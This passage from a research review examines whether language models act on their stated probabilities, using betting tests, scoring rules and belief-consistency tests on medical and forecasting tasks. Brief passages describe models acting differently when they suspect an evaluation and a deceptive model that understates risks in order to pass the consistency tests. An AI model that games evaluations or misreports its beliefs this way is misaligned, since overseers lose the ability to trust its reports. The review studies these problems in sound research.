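| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

A plea for effort improved the models' work in nearly every combination of model and task, so they were clearly capable of better work. For instance, it made the incident reports about 66 words longer, with more concrete recommendations. Offering a preferred outcome had no detectable effect.

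The rankings can still be useful for a betting test, because accepting or refusing a bet requires only that the model rank the outcomes, which these models did reliably. Under a scoring rule, the person or model must also find the exact report that earns the best score, and the reward is supposed to motivate that effort. Zhou and Ackerman's result gives some reason to rely more on models' choices between prizes than on prizes making models more careful.

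Offers of money don't seem to make models more careful either. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and copying distorted text. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.1% when the prompt ruled out any payment and 68.6% when it offered $0.50 per correct answer. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference.

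Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation. That goes too far, since a reasoning model can write more before it answers, and the models Zhou and Ackerman tested did better when asked to try harder. The experiment also left little room for extra effort. Belotti and colleagues set reasoning effort to high wherever it was adjustable and limited each reply to 2,048 tokens of text, and models were already almost perfect on four of the eight tasks.

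Wang and colleagues also checked whether payment affects the consistency of choices made by the four older models in their budget study. The models divided points between two assets, or between themselves and another player, and received a score from 0 to 1 for how well their choices fit a single utility function. Removing the payment rule had almost no effect on the scores. The largest reported change was a drop of 0.004 for GPT-4o. This test could miss a change in preferences, because a model that became more cautious in every round could be just as consistent as before.

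Larger stakes substantially affected only Qwen2.5 7B. Its score on the investment task fell from 0.980 to 0.932 when the returns were 10 times larger, to 0.899 at 100 times and to 0.802 at 1,000 times. Qwen may have handled the larger numbers badly, since an agent that cared more about larger payoffs would presumably choose more carefully.

### Doubting the promise

A model might ignore a promised payoff because it doesn't believe the promise. Whether disbelief should change its behavior depends on the task. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability *d* that the experimenter will pay, and that nothing happens otherwise. The difference in value between two bets, A and B, is then

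d × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B)

Doubt about payment shrinks the difference in expected value between the two bets but doesn't change which one is better. A model that assigns only a 1% chance to being paid should still pick the same bet as one that assigns 100%. If it assigns 0%, the two bets are worth the same and it has no reason to prefer either.

Doubt about whether the payoff is real matters more when the payoff competes with another motive. Suppose a model has 70% credence in a claim, so an even bet of 10 points on it is worth 4 points on average. Suppose also that the model values looking prudent by declining the bet as much as 1 point. It accepts if it is certain the points are real, but if it gives that only a 20% chance, the bet is worth 0.8 points and it declines. An experimenter who took the payoffs at face value would conclude that its credence was below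 50%. Reluctance to make an extra effort can outweigh a doubtful payoff in the same way, so a model could have good reason to choose sensibly between bets and still not work harder for a prize.

A model can also look risk averse if it doubts some payouts more than others. If it fully trusts the experimenter to pay a sure amount but thinks there is a 10% chance that the gamble is a trick and pays nothing, it will value a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at only 9. That reduction is close to the largest shifts for Opus 5, though nobody has shown that distrust caused them.

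Disbelief probably doesn't fully explain Zhou and Ackerman's result. When they promised outcomes that most models would consider harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated outcome, even with refusals excluded. If the models had ignored the sponsor because they thought it was fictional, the harmful outcomes shouldn't have mattered either. However, habits learned in training might make a model write worse after reading harmful text, whether or not it believes the promise.

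A model that suspects a test has a different reason to discount the stated payoffs. It may act as though what matters is how evaluators will judge its answer, and choose what they would expect a responsible assistant to choose. The benchmark's 31 variations in wording included statements that the tokens were hypothetical, that they were real, and that the task was part of an AI safety evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed their choices across these wordings, while Opus 5's point of indifference varied by about 0.9 tokens. But the researchers reported the variations together and left out the most extreme 20%, which could include the wordings that would reveal an effect of disbelief or suspicion.

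An experimenter could rely less on trust by delivering rewards within the conversation, such as extra attempts at a task the model is already working on. Early rewards would appear in the conversation before the model made later choices. Repeating the same bets with rewards that sometimes fail to arrive would test whether the credibility of the rewards affects the model's choices.

### Rewards that change the model

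During training, a reward can change a model without any promise. The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is an example. The model answers a question and states a probability *q* that its answer is correct. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

If answers of this kind are correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is

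p² − (q − p)²

As with the quadratic score, the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The *p*² term also rewards it for finding answers that are more likely to be correct. If the squared penalty were replaced with a logarithmic one, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 would earn 0, which is more than the expected reward of about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct.

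The formula resembles the one for paying people, but *p* has a different meaning. When an experimenter pays a person, *p* is the person's own credence, because the person uses it to decide which report will pay best. In training, the rewards come from actual outcomes, so *p* is how often the model's answers are correct. Training therefore favors accurate reports, whether or not they match what guides the model's choices.

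Suppose a model bets as if it were 90% sure of a certain type of answer, but is right only 70% of the time. Reporting 0.9 would match its bets but carry an average penalty of 0.25. Reporting 0.7 carries an average penalty of 0.21, so training pushes the report toward 0.7. If the same internal state produces both the report and the bets, the model may also bet less confidently. If different states produce them, the model could learn to report 70% and still bet as if it were 90% sure. Sun and colleagues found something like this in their hail task, where training on accurate probabilities improved the reports but made them agree less often with the model's decisions.

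Training can also leave a model with no desire for a high score. Anagnou and Salge point out that a deployed model no longer receives the reward and keeps only the behavior it learned. A model trained this way might state careful probabilities out of habit and be indifferent to points offered in a prompt. If points failed to motivate it, that would be little evidence about whether its probabilities are accurate or whether it acts on them.

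## Testing reports against decisions without assuming a utility function

Betting tests usually assume something about a model's utility function, for example that it increases with the points on offer. In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues proposed a test that drops this assumption. It checks whether any utility function could reconcile a model's choices with its stated probability. If no nearly rational agent who held that probability would have made those choices under any utility function, the stated probability is not the belief the model acted on.

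### Nearly rational agents

An agent that strictly maximizes expected utility takes the best action every time. Language models are less regular, so the framework allows for some randomness. Given evidence *x*, such as a description of a patient, the agent picks the probabilities λ of taking each action that maximize

Σ λ(a) × EU(a, x) − C(λ)

where EU(a, x) = Σ P(θ | x) × u(a, θ) is the expected utility of action *a*. The function C makes some mixtures of actions costlier than others, and it keeps the agent from always taking the single best one. Yamin and colleagues call this agent a perturbed utility maximizer.

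Different choices of C give different kinds of agent. If C is Σ λ(a) ln λ(a), the agent follows the noisy-choice formula that Buchanan and Foster applied to logits. Another C penalizes departures from a default policy, much as developers often penalize a model during training for drifting from its earlier behavior. The class also includes agents for which attention takes effort and agents that prepare for the worst of several possible utility functions.

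The utility function may depend on the action and the true state, but not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, any behavior would pass, because a utility function could favor whatever the agent does with each patient. However, a doctor might treat a frail patient more readily than a robust one with the same risk, because a missed illness would do the frail patient more harm. Under the restriction, the framework has to count that difference as part of the doctor's belief.

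### Sufficiency

The first condition, sufficiency, is that the report contains all the information about the outcome that the agent's action reflects. An observer who already knows the report should not be able to predict the outcome any better by learning the action.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of an illness for each of 100 patients and treats 50 of them. Of the patients it treats, 25 (50%) turn out to be ill, compared with 5 (10%) of the rest. The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill, but the model treated ill patients more often than healthy ones despite reporting the same chance for everyone. An agent that really believed each patient had a 30% chance of being ill would see the same expected utilities in every case. It would treat each patient with the same probability, so its choices would be unrelated to who was ill.

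No utility function can explain this discrepancy. Yamin and colleagues show that prospect theory can't either, so loss aversion and the overweighting of small probabilities would not account for it.

Two other explanations remain. The model might care more about frail patients, who might also be ill more often than it realizes. Or its reports might be noisy. If it has a credence of 10% for some patients and 50% for others, but sometimes reports 30% for both groups, its actions will show a difference that those reports don't. Such a model has credences that guide its choices, but a single report measures them poorly.

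### Monotonicity

The second condition is that choices shift steadily in one direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions, a model that favors treatment for the ill should treat more often when it reports a 60% probability of illness than when it reports 30%.

A third action complicates matters, because deferring may become more common and then less common as the risk rises. The solution is to give each action a score for how much more worthwhile it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy:

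d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy)

The average score of the model's choices must not fall as the reported probability rises. In the invented example below, ruling out the illness scores 0, deferring scores 0.4 and diagnosing it scores 1.

| Reported probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.82 |

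Nobody knows a model's real scores, so Yamin and colleagues search for the set of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that makes the smallest step between neighboring groups as large as possible. In the example, the smallest step is 0.26. Raising the score for deferring to about 0.71 makes both steps 0.39, which is the maximum for the smallest step. A positive maximum means that choices are strictly monotone, and a negative one means that no set of scores makes every step positive.

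Because the search allows any scores, it also allows strange preferences. A model that diagnosed an illness less often as its reported probability rose would pass, since some utility function gives a higher score to diagnosing healthy people. A model that always bet against its own forecast at a fixed price could also pass, as an agent that prefers to lose. Catching that error requires an assumption about which payoff is better.

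### Why passing is not proof

Neither condition implies the other. The model in the 30% example could still treat more often as its reports rose, which would satisfy only monotonicity. A model that treated everyone at 20%, nobody at 40% and half of its patients at 60% would satisfy sufficiency but not monotonicity.

Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold if and only if some agent of this general kind could believe the reported probabilities and produce the same data. (For this result, they slightly relax the technical requirements on C.) Monotonicity guarantees that some utility function and some C make the observed choice rates optimal. Sufficiency guarantees that an agent relying only on the report would reproduce the relationship between actions and outcomes. When both conditions hold, no further analysis of the same reports, actions and outcomes can distinguish the model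 from such an agent.

Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to "failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it. One reason is that, for a yes-or-no outcome, neither these conditions nor the cost estimates can detect a distortion that keeps the patients in the same order of risk. A deceptive model could understate every risk by always reporting half its credence and still pass.

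A model that always defers also passes, whatever it reports. Its actions carry no information about outcomes, and its average score is constant, so it never falls. Strict monotonicity is therefore a more informative test than the weak version in the theorem.

### Results from four medical tasks

The experiment used the same four medical settings and four models as the researchers' later work on costs. Each setting had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated the questions about each case five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

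They first tested sufficiency by estimating conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome when the report is known. This quantity should be zero if the report is sufficient. The estimates were above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task, so the test rejected sufficiency every time.

To see how much this mattered, they trained one statistical model to predict the illness from the report alone and another from the report and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error. In the invented example with 100 patients, the error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, or by 19%.

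| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Childhood fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The gains averaged about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and most of that came from heart disease. Llama's actions revealed much more information that was missing from its reports. Only 8 of the 16 gains were clearly above zero, so the unanimous rejections seem less serious.

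The repeated questions may also have inflated the first test's result. Five answers about one patient share the same outcome, so a test that compares each answer with its nearest neighbors may partly detect which answers belong to the same patient. The researchers avoided this in the prediction comparison by never splitting a patient's answers between training and test data. They describe no such safeguard for the first test, so the prediction gains are probably more reliable evidence.

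When the researchers recalibrated each model's reported probabilities to match observed frequencies, the estimated violation rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Recalibration can change the probability assigned to a group of patients, but it can't separate patients who received the same probability, and it may merge groups that the original reports kept apart.

Noise is a more promising explanation. When the researchers repeated the same probability question, the answers typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points. Smolin and Wilder later reran the sufficiency check using a belief inferred from many answers instead of one report. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% relative to how often the outcome occurred. Those models were also newer, so noisy reports may account for only part of the difference.

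Nine of the 16 combinations were strictly monotone, six were consistent with weak monotonicity, and one, Llama on childhood fever, violated it slightly, with a score of −0.011. No model was clearly strictly monotone on diabetes. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning showed almost no violation of sufficiency on diabetes, as one would expect from a model that nearly always took the same action.

These tests can also help researchers choose how to ask for a probability. In their later study of costs, Yamin and colleagues found that reports satisfied the conditions better when the question was plain than when it also specified the costs of errors.

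### Reports that don't add up

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reports were consistent with one another. If a patient's blood pressure is unknown, the probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities for each possible blood pressure, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(ill) = Σ P(ill | z) × P(z)

A model's credences should obey the law of iterated expectation, also known here as the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks a patient is equally likely to have high or normal blood pressure, and puts the chance of illness at 40% in the first case and 10% in the second. It should give 25% when it doesn't know the blood pressure. If it gives 30%, the error is 5 percentage points, or a sixth of its report. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out, a predictor that violates this law gives answers that depend on how the question is divided into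 cases.

The researchers compared the models' errors with those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The language models' errors were usually much larger, and no model was consistently the best. Doing well on the decision tests didn't guarantee small errors.

A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Sufficiency and monotonicity compare one report per patient with one action, so a model could satisfy them by acting faithfully on 30% when it doesn't know the blood pressure, 40% when it is high and 10% when it is normal, even though the three numbers don't fit together. Conversely, as with the sure-loss test, a model could give consistent probabilities and ignore them when it acts.

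Some of the inconsistency probably comes from asking for each number in a separate conversation, which is a harder test than asking for them all in one, as it is with price lists. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models generally followed basic rules of probability within a single dialogue but often broke them across separate conversations.

### When the stakes change the report

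A credence should also stay the same when the stakes of a decision change. A patient is no more likely to be ill because missing the illness would be more harmful. Within one task, the two conditions can fail to detect this kind of error, because credences can shift and still satisfy both if the patients stay in the same order.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in six small open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They used 200 prediction cases from 20 datasets, including one on whether students would drop out of university. They first asked for each probability five times without mentioning a decision. In new conversations, they stated the loss from each kind of error and asked for a probability and an action together. They used five pairs of losses and described them in eight ways,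 including as insurance, trading and a bet.

Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers estimated how large a gap noise alone would produce. If answers have a standard deviation of σ₁ in the decision prompt and σ₂ in the original prompt, the expected gap between one new answer and the average of five old ones is

√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

With both standard deviations at 10 percentage points, this is about 9 points. After allowing for noise, the models' probabilities still shifted by 16 to 24 points when they answered without reasoning first.

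Stating the costs also allows a stricter test, because each reported probability then implies one correct action. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability reported in the same reply. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut this share to 5–8% for the three best models.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to repeat its own original probability and choose the action that probability implied. Both kinds of error fell. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects but less well to unfamiliar descriptions of the costs. When training had excluded every description of a similar type, models trained to answer directly still chose the wrong action 16% to 43% of the time. They had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of problem better than they had learned the general rule.

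These results come from small models, and larger ones may be steadier. In the February experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed their reports when the prompt mentioned a scoring rule, though a scoring rule is a milder test than a mistake with serious consequences.

### Tests that need no reports or outcomes

The sufficiency test can be run only if we know which patients were ill. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes three measures of consistency that don't require knowing the outcomes. They rely on representation theorems, which establish that behavior obeys certain rules if and only if some objective (a set of probabilities, a utility function or both) could have produced it.

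| Theorem | What the model provides | What could explain its answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Probabilities of related events | One coherent set of probabilities | Largest guaranteed profit against it, per unit staked |
| Afriat | Purchases at various prices | One utility function | 1 minus an efficiency index |
| Echenique and Saito | Investments that pay off in different events | One set of probabilities and one utility function | 1 minus a similar index |

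The first penalty measures the sure loss that Andrews and Sarkar calculated for fifteen models. The second measures inconsistency in a model's preferences. Suppose a model buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for $10 when apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, again for $10. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other. The contradiction disappears only if the analyst ignores alternatives that cost 80% or more of what the model spent, so the efficiency index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

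Echenique and Saito's 2015 theorem is the most directly relevant to credences, because it tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model has $80 to spend on two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry.

| Round | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 100 | 50 |
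| 2 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 65 | 90 |

A risk-averse or risk-neutral agent buys more rain tickets than dry ones at $0.60 only if its credence in rain is at least 60%. At a lower credence, it could even out the two payouts and so reduce its risk without lowering its average return. By the same reasoning, the second round implies a credence of at most 40%. No single credence fits both rounds, whatever the exact shape of the agent's utility function.

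The penalty measures how much of the data an analyst must set aside to remove the contradiction. Here, the analyst must ignore every pair of payouts in which the smaller is at least 65% of the larger, which gives an index of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.35.

A model with no penalty has passed every test of that standard of rationality that can be applied to its answers. However, Andrews stresses that its beliefs and goals could still be terrible, so he suggests using the penalties alongside other training signals.

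The third test also assumes more than the framework of Yamin and colleagues does. It requires an agent that doesn't seek risk, values money equally in every event, and doesn't dislike unknown odds, though some models have shown that dislike in experiments with urns. Andrews notes that economists have developed versions that relax some of these assumptions, but choices alone may not show which version is right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) separates a model's choices into beliefs, utilities and a tendency to pick the best option, and acknowledges that prospect theory and other theories would divide the same choices differently.

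In August 2026, Andrews found no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's test, or a related one, to language models. If a model passed the test, an experimenter could calculate the range of credences that fit its purchases and check whether its stated probability fell within that range. This would test the size of the stated probabilities as well as their order, so it could catch a model that always reported half its credence.

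## Predicting many choices from one inferred belief

With one report and one choice per case, a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. If a model gives a patient a 25% chance of kidney disease and then recommends a test that is worthwhile only above 33%, the reported probability may have been too low, or the recommendation may have been a mistake. More answers about the same patient would help show which, so Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen answers from each model about each case and tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict them.

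They interpret the hidden number as the model's degree of belief and treat every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect sign of it. Examiners similarly infer a pupil's ability from many questions because no single question measures it well.

### The equations

The statistical model has two parts:

z_i ~ P(η)

a_ij | z_i ~ F_j(z_i), independently for each j

Here z_i is the language model's credence in case *i*, a number between 0 and 1. P is the distribution of credences across the cases, with parameters η. The answer to question *j* about case *i* is a_ij, and the link function F_j gives the probability of each possible answer at a given credence. "Independently" means that once the credence is known, one answer doesn't help predict another, so any correlation between the answers comes from their shared dependence on z.

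The test would be trivial if the link functions could take any form. An observer could write a model's thirteen yes-or-no decisions about a patient as the binary digits of a single number. If F_1 returned the first digit, F_2 the second and so on, that number would reproduce every decision, even if the decisions were unrelated. Withholding some decisions when inferring the number would expose a code for random choices, but a number that combined several unrelated habits might still predict the withheld decisions well. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so the prediction has to work in the way a belief would.

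Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only simple curves that rise with the credence. For a yes-or-no decision, the curve is

ln[Pr(yes)/Pr(no)] = α_j + β_j × ln[z/(1 − z)]

The left side is the log odds of answering yes, and the last term contains the log odds of the credence. β_j must be positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. A larger β_j makes the switch from no to yes sharper, and α_j shifts the curve left or right. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when the log odds of its credence equal −α_j/β_j, and that credence is its fitted decision threshold.

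If β_j is 1, a threshold of one third requires an α_j of 0.69. A model with these values answers yes 67% of the time at a credence of 0.5 and 18% of the time at 0.1. If β_j is 5 and α_j is 3.47, the threshold is still one third, but the model answers yes 97% of the time at 0.5 and almost never at 0.1.

The stated probability has its own link function, a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Its mean is z, and φ sets how tightly the reports cluster around z. When z is 0.3 and φ is 20, for example, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.10. This link function ties the hidden number z to the probability scale. Without it, a z of 0.3 would mean only that the case ranked above one at 0.2.

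These assumptions include the monotonicity and sufficiency conditions of Yamin and colleagues, with sufficiency now applied between a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number for each case, but neither noticeably improved the predictions for any language model. A second number could have captured, for example, how much harm a missed diagnosis would do to a particular patient, so such considerations probably had little effect on the answers.

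### Sixteen questions about each case

Each language model judged 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, it read a profile of an American adult from a national health survey and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify hidden werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it judged whether the average response in a social-science survey experiment would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

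Three of the sixteen questions asked how likely the event was. The model answered one with a number, one with a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five probability ranges. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One decision question did not specify the stakes. The other twelve posed four decision problems in three framings each: a probability threshold of 1/(*r* + 1), a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1, and a false negative that is *r* times as bad as a false positive.

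An agent that cares only about average payoffs should treat the three framings alike. The table shows the calculation for the kidney decision when *r* is 2.

| Framing | Credence 0.40 | Credence 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 0.40 is above the threshold, so screen | 0.30 is below the threshold, so don't screen |
| Bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 | 0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 1 = 0.20, so accept | 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.10, so decline |
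| A missed case costs 2, needless screening costs 1 | Expected cost is 0.60 with screening and 0.80 without, so screen | Expected cost is 0.70 with screening and 0.60 without, so don't screen |

The other values of *r* were 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The matched questions therefore included no case where the model should act only if the event was more likely than not.

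The nine language models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could parse all sixteen answers. Seven models lost fewer than 5% of their cases in every setting, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases, so its results there are less certain.

### How much one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred the credence from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred the credence from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often the predictions correctly rank two cases that received different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

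The capable models scored about 0.80 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and their chance of acting rose slowly and unevenly with the inferred credence. The strongest models came close to switching at a single point.

High concordance alone doesn't show that a credence connects the answers. A profile of an elderly patient with high blood pressure could prompt "likely" in one conversation and "screen" in another through two separate associations. The answers would then agree because both depend on the profile.

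A harder test asked for predictions about a kind of question that the statistical model had never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves with one shared rule:

ln[Pr(yes)/Pr(no)] = α + β × (ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[τ_j/(1 − τ_j)])

where τ_j is the threshold that the instructions imply. A model that follows its instructions exactly has an α of 0, because its choices then switch where its credence equals τ_j. Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on two framings and tested it on the third, fitted it on two settings and tested it on the third, and then did both at once. In the combined test, for example, thresholds and error costs in the kidney and survey tasks had to predict bets in Werewolf.

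For the most capable models, these predictions ranked yes-or-no decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models. If the models relied on separate associations for each kind of question, there would be little reason to expect one rule to carry over so well, so this result is better evidence for a common credence than the first test.

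All the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a strong model could write down a probability in each conversation and compare it with the threshold. A credence would still be guiding the choice, but the results may not hold for a model that has to answer immediately. For instance, GPT-5.5 without reasoning often failed to follow a probability even when Sun and colleagues supplied it.

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much predictive power a single stated probability retains. They compared predictions based on that number alone with predictions based on all the answers except the one being predicted, counting only concordance above chance (0.50). For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, its share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%. The actual share was over 90% for the best models but much lower for weak ones, so a poor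 match between a weak model's report and its bet may partly reflect a poor report.

### The right order with the wrong threshold

A model can rank cases consistently and still use the wrong probability threshold for betting. Suppose a model gives five patients credences of 10%, 20%, 40%, 45% and 70%. At odds of 2:1 it should bet on the last three, but if it accepts bets only above 50%, it will bet only on the last. The concordance is still a perfect 1, because that patient has a higher credence than all the others. But two of the five decisions contradict the model's credences, so the match rate is 60%.

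Smolin and Wilder found this kind of error in the weaker models. They plotted fitted thresholds against the thresholds in the instructions for three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions more closely than Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B. The weaker models' thresholds also differed between framings that should have been equivalent, and were often higher when the question described a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

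Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain a higher threshold for bets. The prompt also asked whether the model would *recommend* accepting the bet, so a general reluctance to encourage gambling could also raise the threshold. In either case, the model could hold the same credence in all three framings but convert it into a choice differently.

Research on fine-tuning gives some reason to treat the credence and the threshold as separate. When Yamin and colleagues trained small models to act on their own probabilities, unfamiliar framings worsened the decisions more than unfamiliar subjects did. But in models that answered without reasoning, unfamiliar framings moved the probabilities by at most two additional percentage points, while unfamiliar subjects made them shift two to three times as much.

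Small models can also fail to apply a threshold when they are given the probability. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), models saw the probability that an answer was correct and decided whether to give it. When the threshold in the prompt rose by 0.40, the thresholds OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, so any different estimate of its own is unlikely to explain much of its error.

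Newer and larger models can rank cases very well but still differ in when they act. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to an emergency department, then compared the answers with doctors' judgments. The probabilities from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 ranked emergencies above other cases 95% to 99% of the time. With no costs stated, the last three models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but referred 12% to 28% of the patients who didn't need emergency care.

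ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, had caught only 48% of the emergencies in an earlier study of the same cases. A high threshold for referral seems to explain much of this low rate. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies than the service had, without making more needless referrals. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the service missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of needless referrals.

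GPT-5.4 followed a wide range of stated cost ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models the equivalent probability threshold instead of a cost ratio produced similar results in this task, which didn't include a bet.

The earlier study of medical costs provides similar evidence. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict how much an instruction about costs would improve a model's decisions, keeping its stated probabilities fixed. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the real improvements when they assumed that the model adopted the stated costs exactly, and 0.91 when they used the costs that best fitted the model's decisions after the instruction. Some of that increase was inevitable because the costs were fitted to the same decisions, but it is what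 one would expect if the instruction moved the model's decision threshold to the wrong place without changing its beliefs.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Two answers can also disagree because the model's reasoning led to a different credence each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each setting. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning without asking for a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

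The reasoning a model wrote before giving a probability accounted for about half of the variance in its probabilities for the same case (an intraclass correlation of about 0.5). If the probabilities for a patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points overall, those that followed the same reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7.

Smolin and Wilder then sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Both comparisons used the same case, so separate associations with the patient's profile can't explain the difference. But answers that followed the same reasoning came after the same text, and the model may simply have followed what that text suggested.

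When researchers ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, the model may form a different belief in each. If they simply compare the two answers, they will count that difference as a failure to act on its belief.

### Why the bets of 2025 matched so poorly

These results seem to conflict with those of Pal and colleagues, who found that none of their seven models bet on the side its stated probabilities favored more than 79% of the time. The two studies had no models in common. Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, while Smolin and Wilder got their best results from much newer ones. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were far less predictable and had worse thresholds, so progress between model generations probably explains part of the gap.

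The two studies also measured different things. Unlike concordance, a match rate drops whenever a model applies the wrong threshold. In the market experiment, the threshold was the price, which changed with every question. When the model roughly agreed with the market, a small error in the threshold or the credence could therefore change which side of the bet looked favorable.

Suppose a model's estimate varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If its usual credence is 5 points from the price, a report and a bet from separate conversations will favor the same side about 57% of the time, even if the model always acts on its current estimate. At 20 points from the price, they will agree about 96% of the time.

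The GPT models' match rates fell below 50%. Random variation alone can't cause that, but a shifted threshold can. For example, a model might buy No unless its credence is at least 10 points above the price. If most of its stated probabilities are between 0 and 10 points above the price, most of its bets will contradict them, although it will still be more likely to buy Yes when the gap is larger.

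Another experiment from the same research supports this explanation. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the betting paper, a user challenged a model's answers to factual, scientific, coding and mathematical questions. The researchers sorted the answers by the model's confidence and checked whether it kept the more confident ones more often. The average rank correlation, which depends only on order, was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, the two highest of the seven models. These two models also bet against their reports most often. The comparison isn't exact, because this experiment measured confidence by token probability and its questions weren't forecasts.

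The market price gave the models a reason to revise their estimates, whereas Smolin and Wilder used the same odds for every patient, so the odds gave the model no information about who was ill. They also let the model decline to bet, which the market prompt did not allow.

Pal and colleagues suspect that their results arise both because confidence was measured poorly and because the models lack a stable internal confidence. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models had both problems, since their stated probabilities reflected the inferred belief poorly and that belief predicted their choices poorly.

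The shared rule for unseen framings could help separate these explanations in the market data, with the price as τ_j and the stated probability as z. A β near zero would mean that the bets depended little on the reports. A clearly positive β with an α far from zero would mean that the bets followed the reports but switched sides at the wrong price. Running the same bets on current models would test how much of the old mismatch came from the models and how much from the task.

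## Whether models answer less when errors cost more

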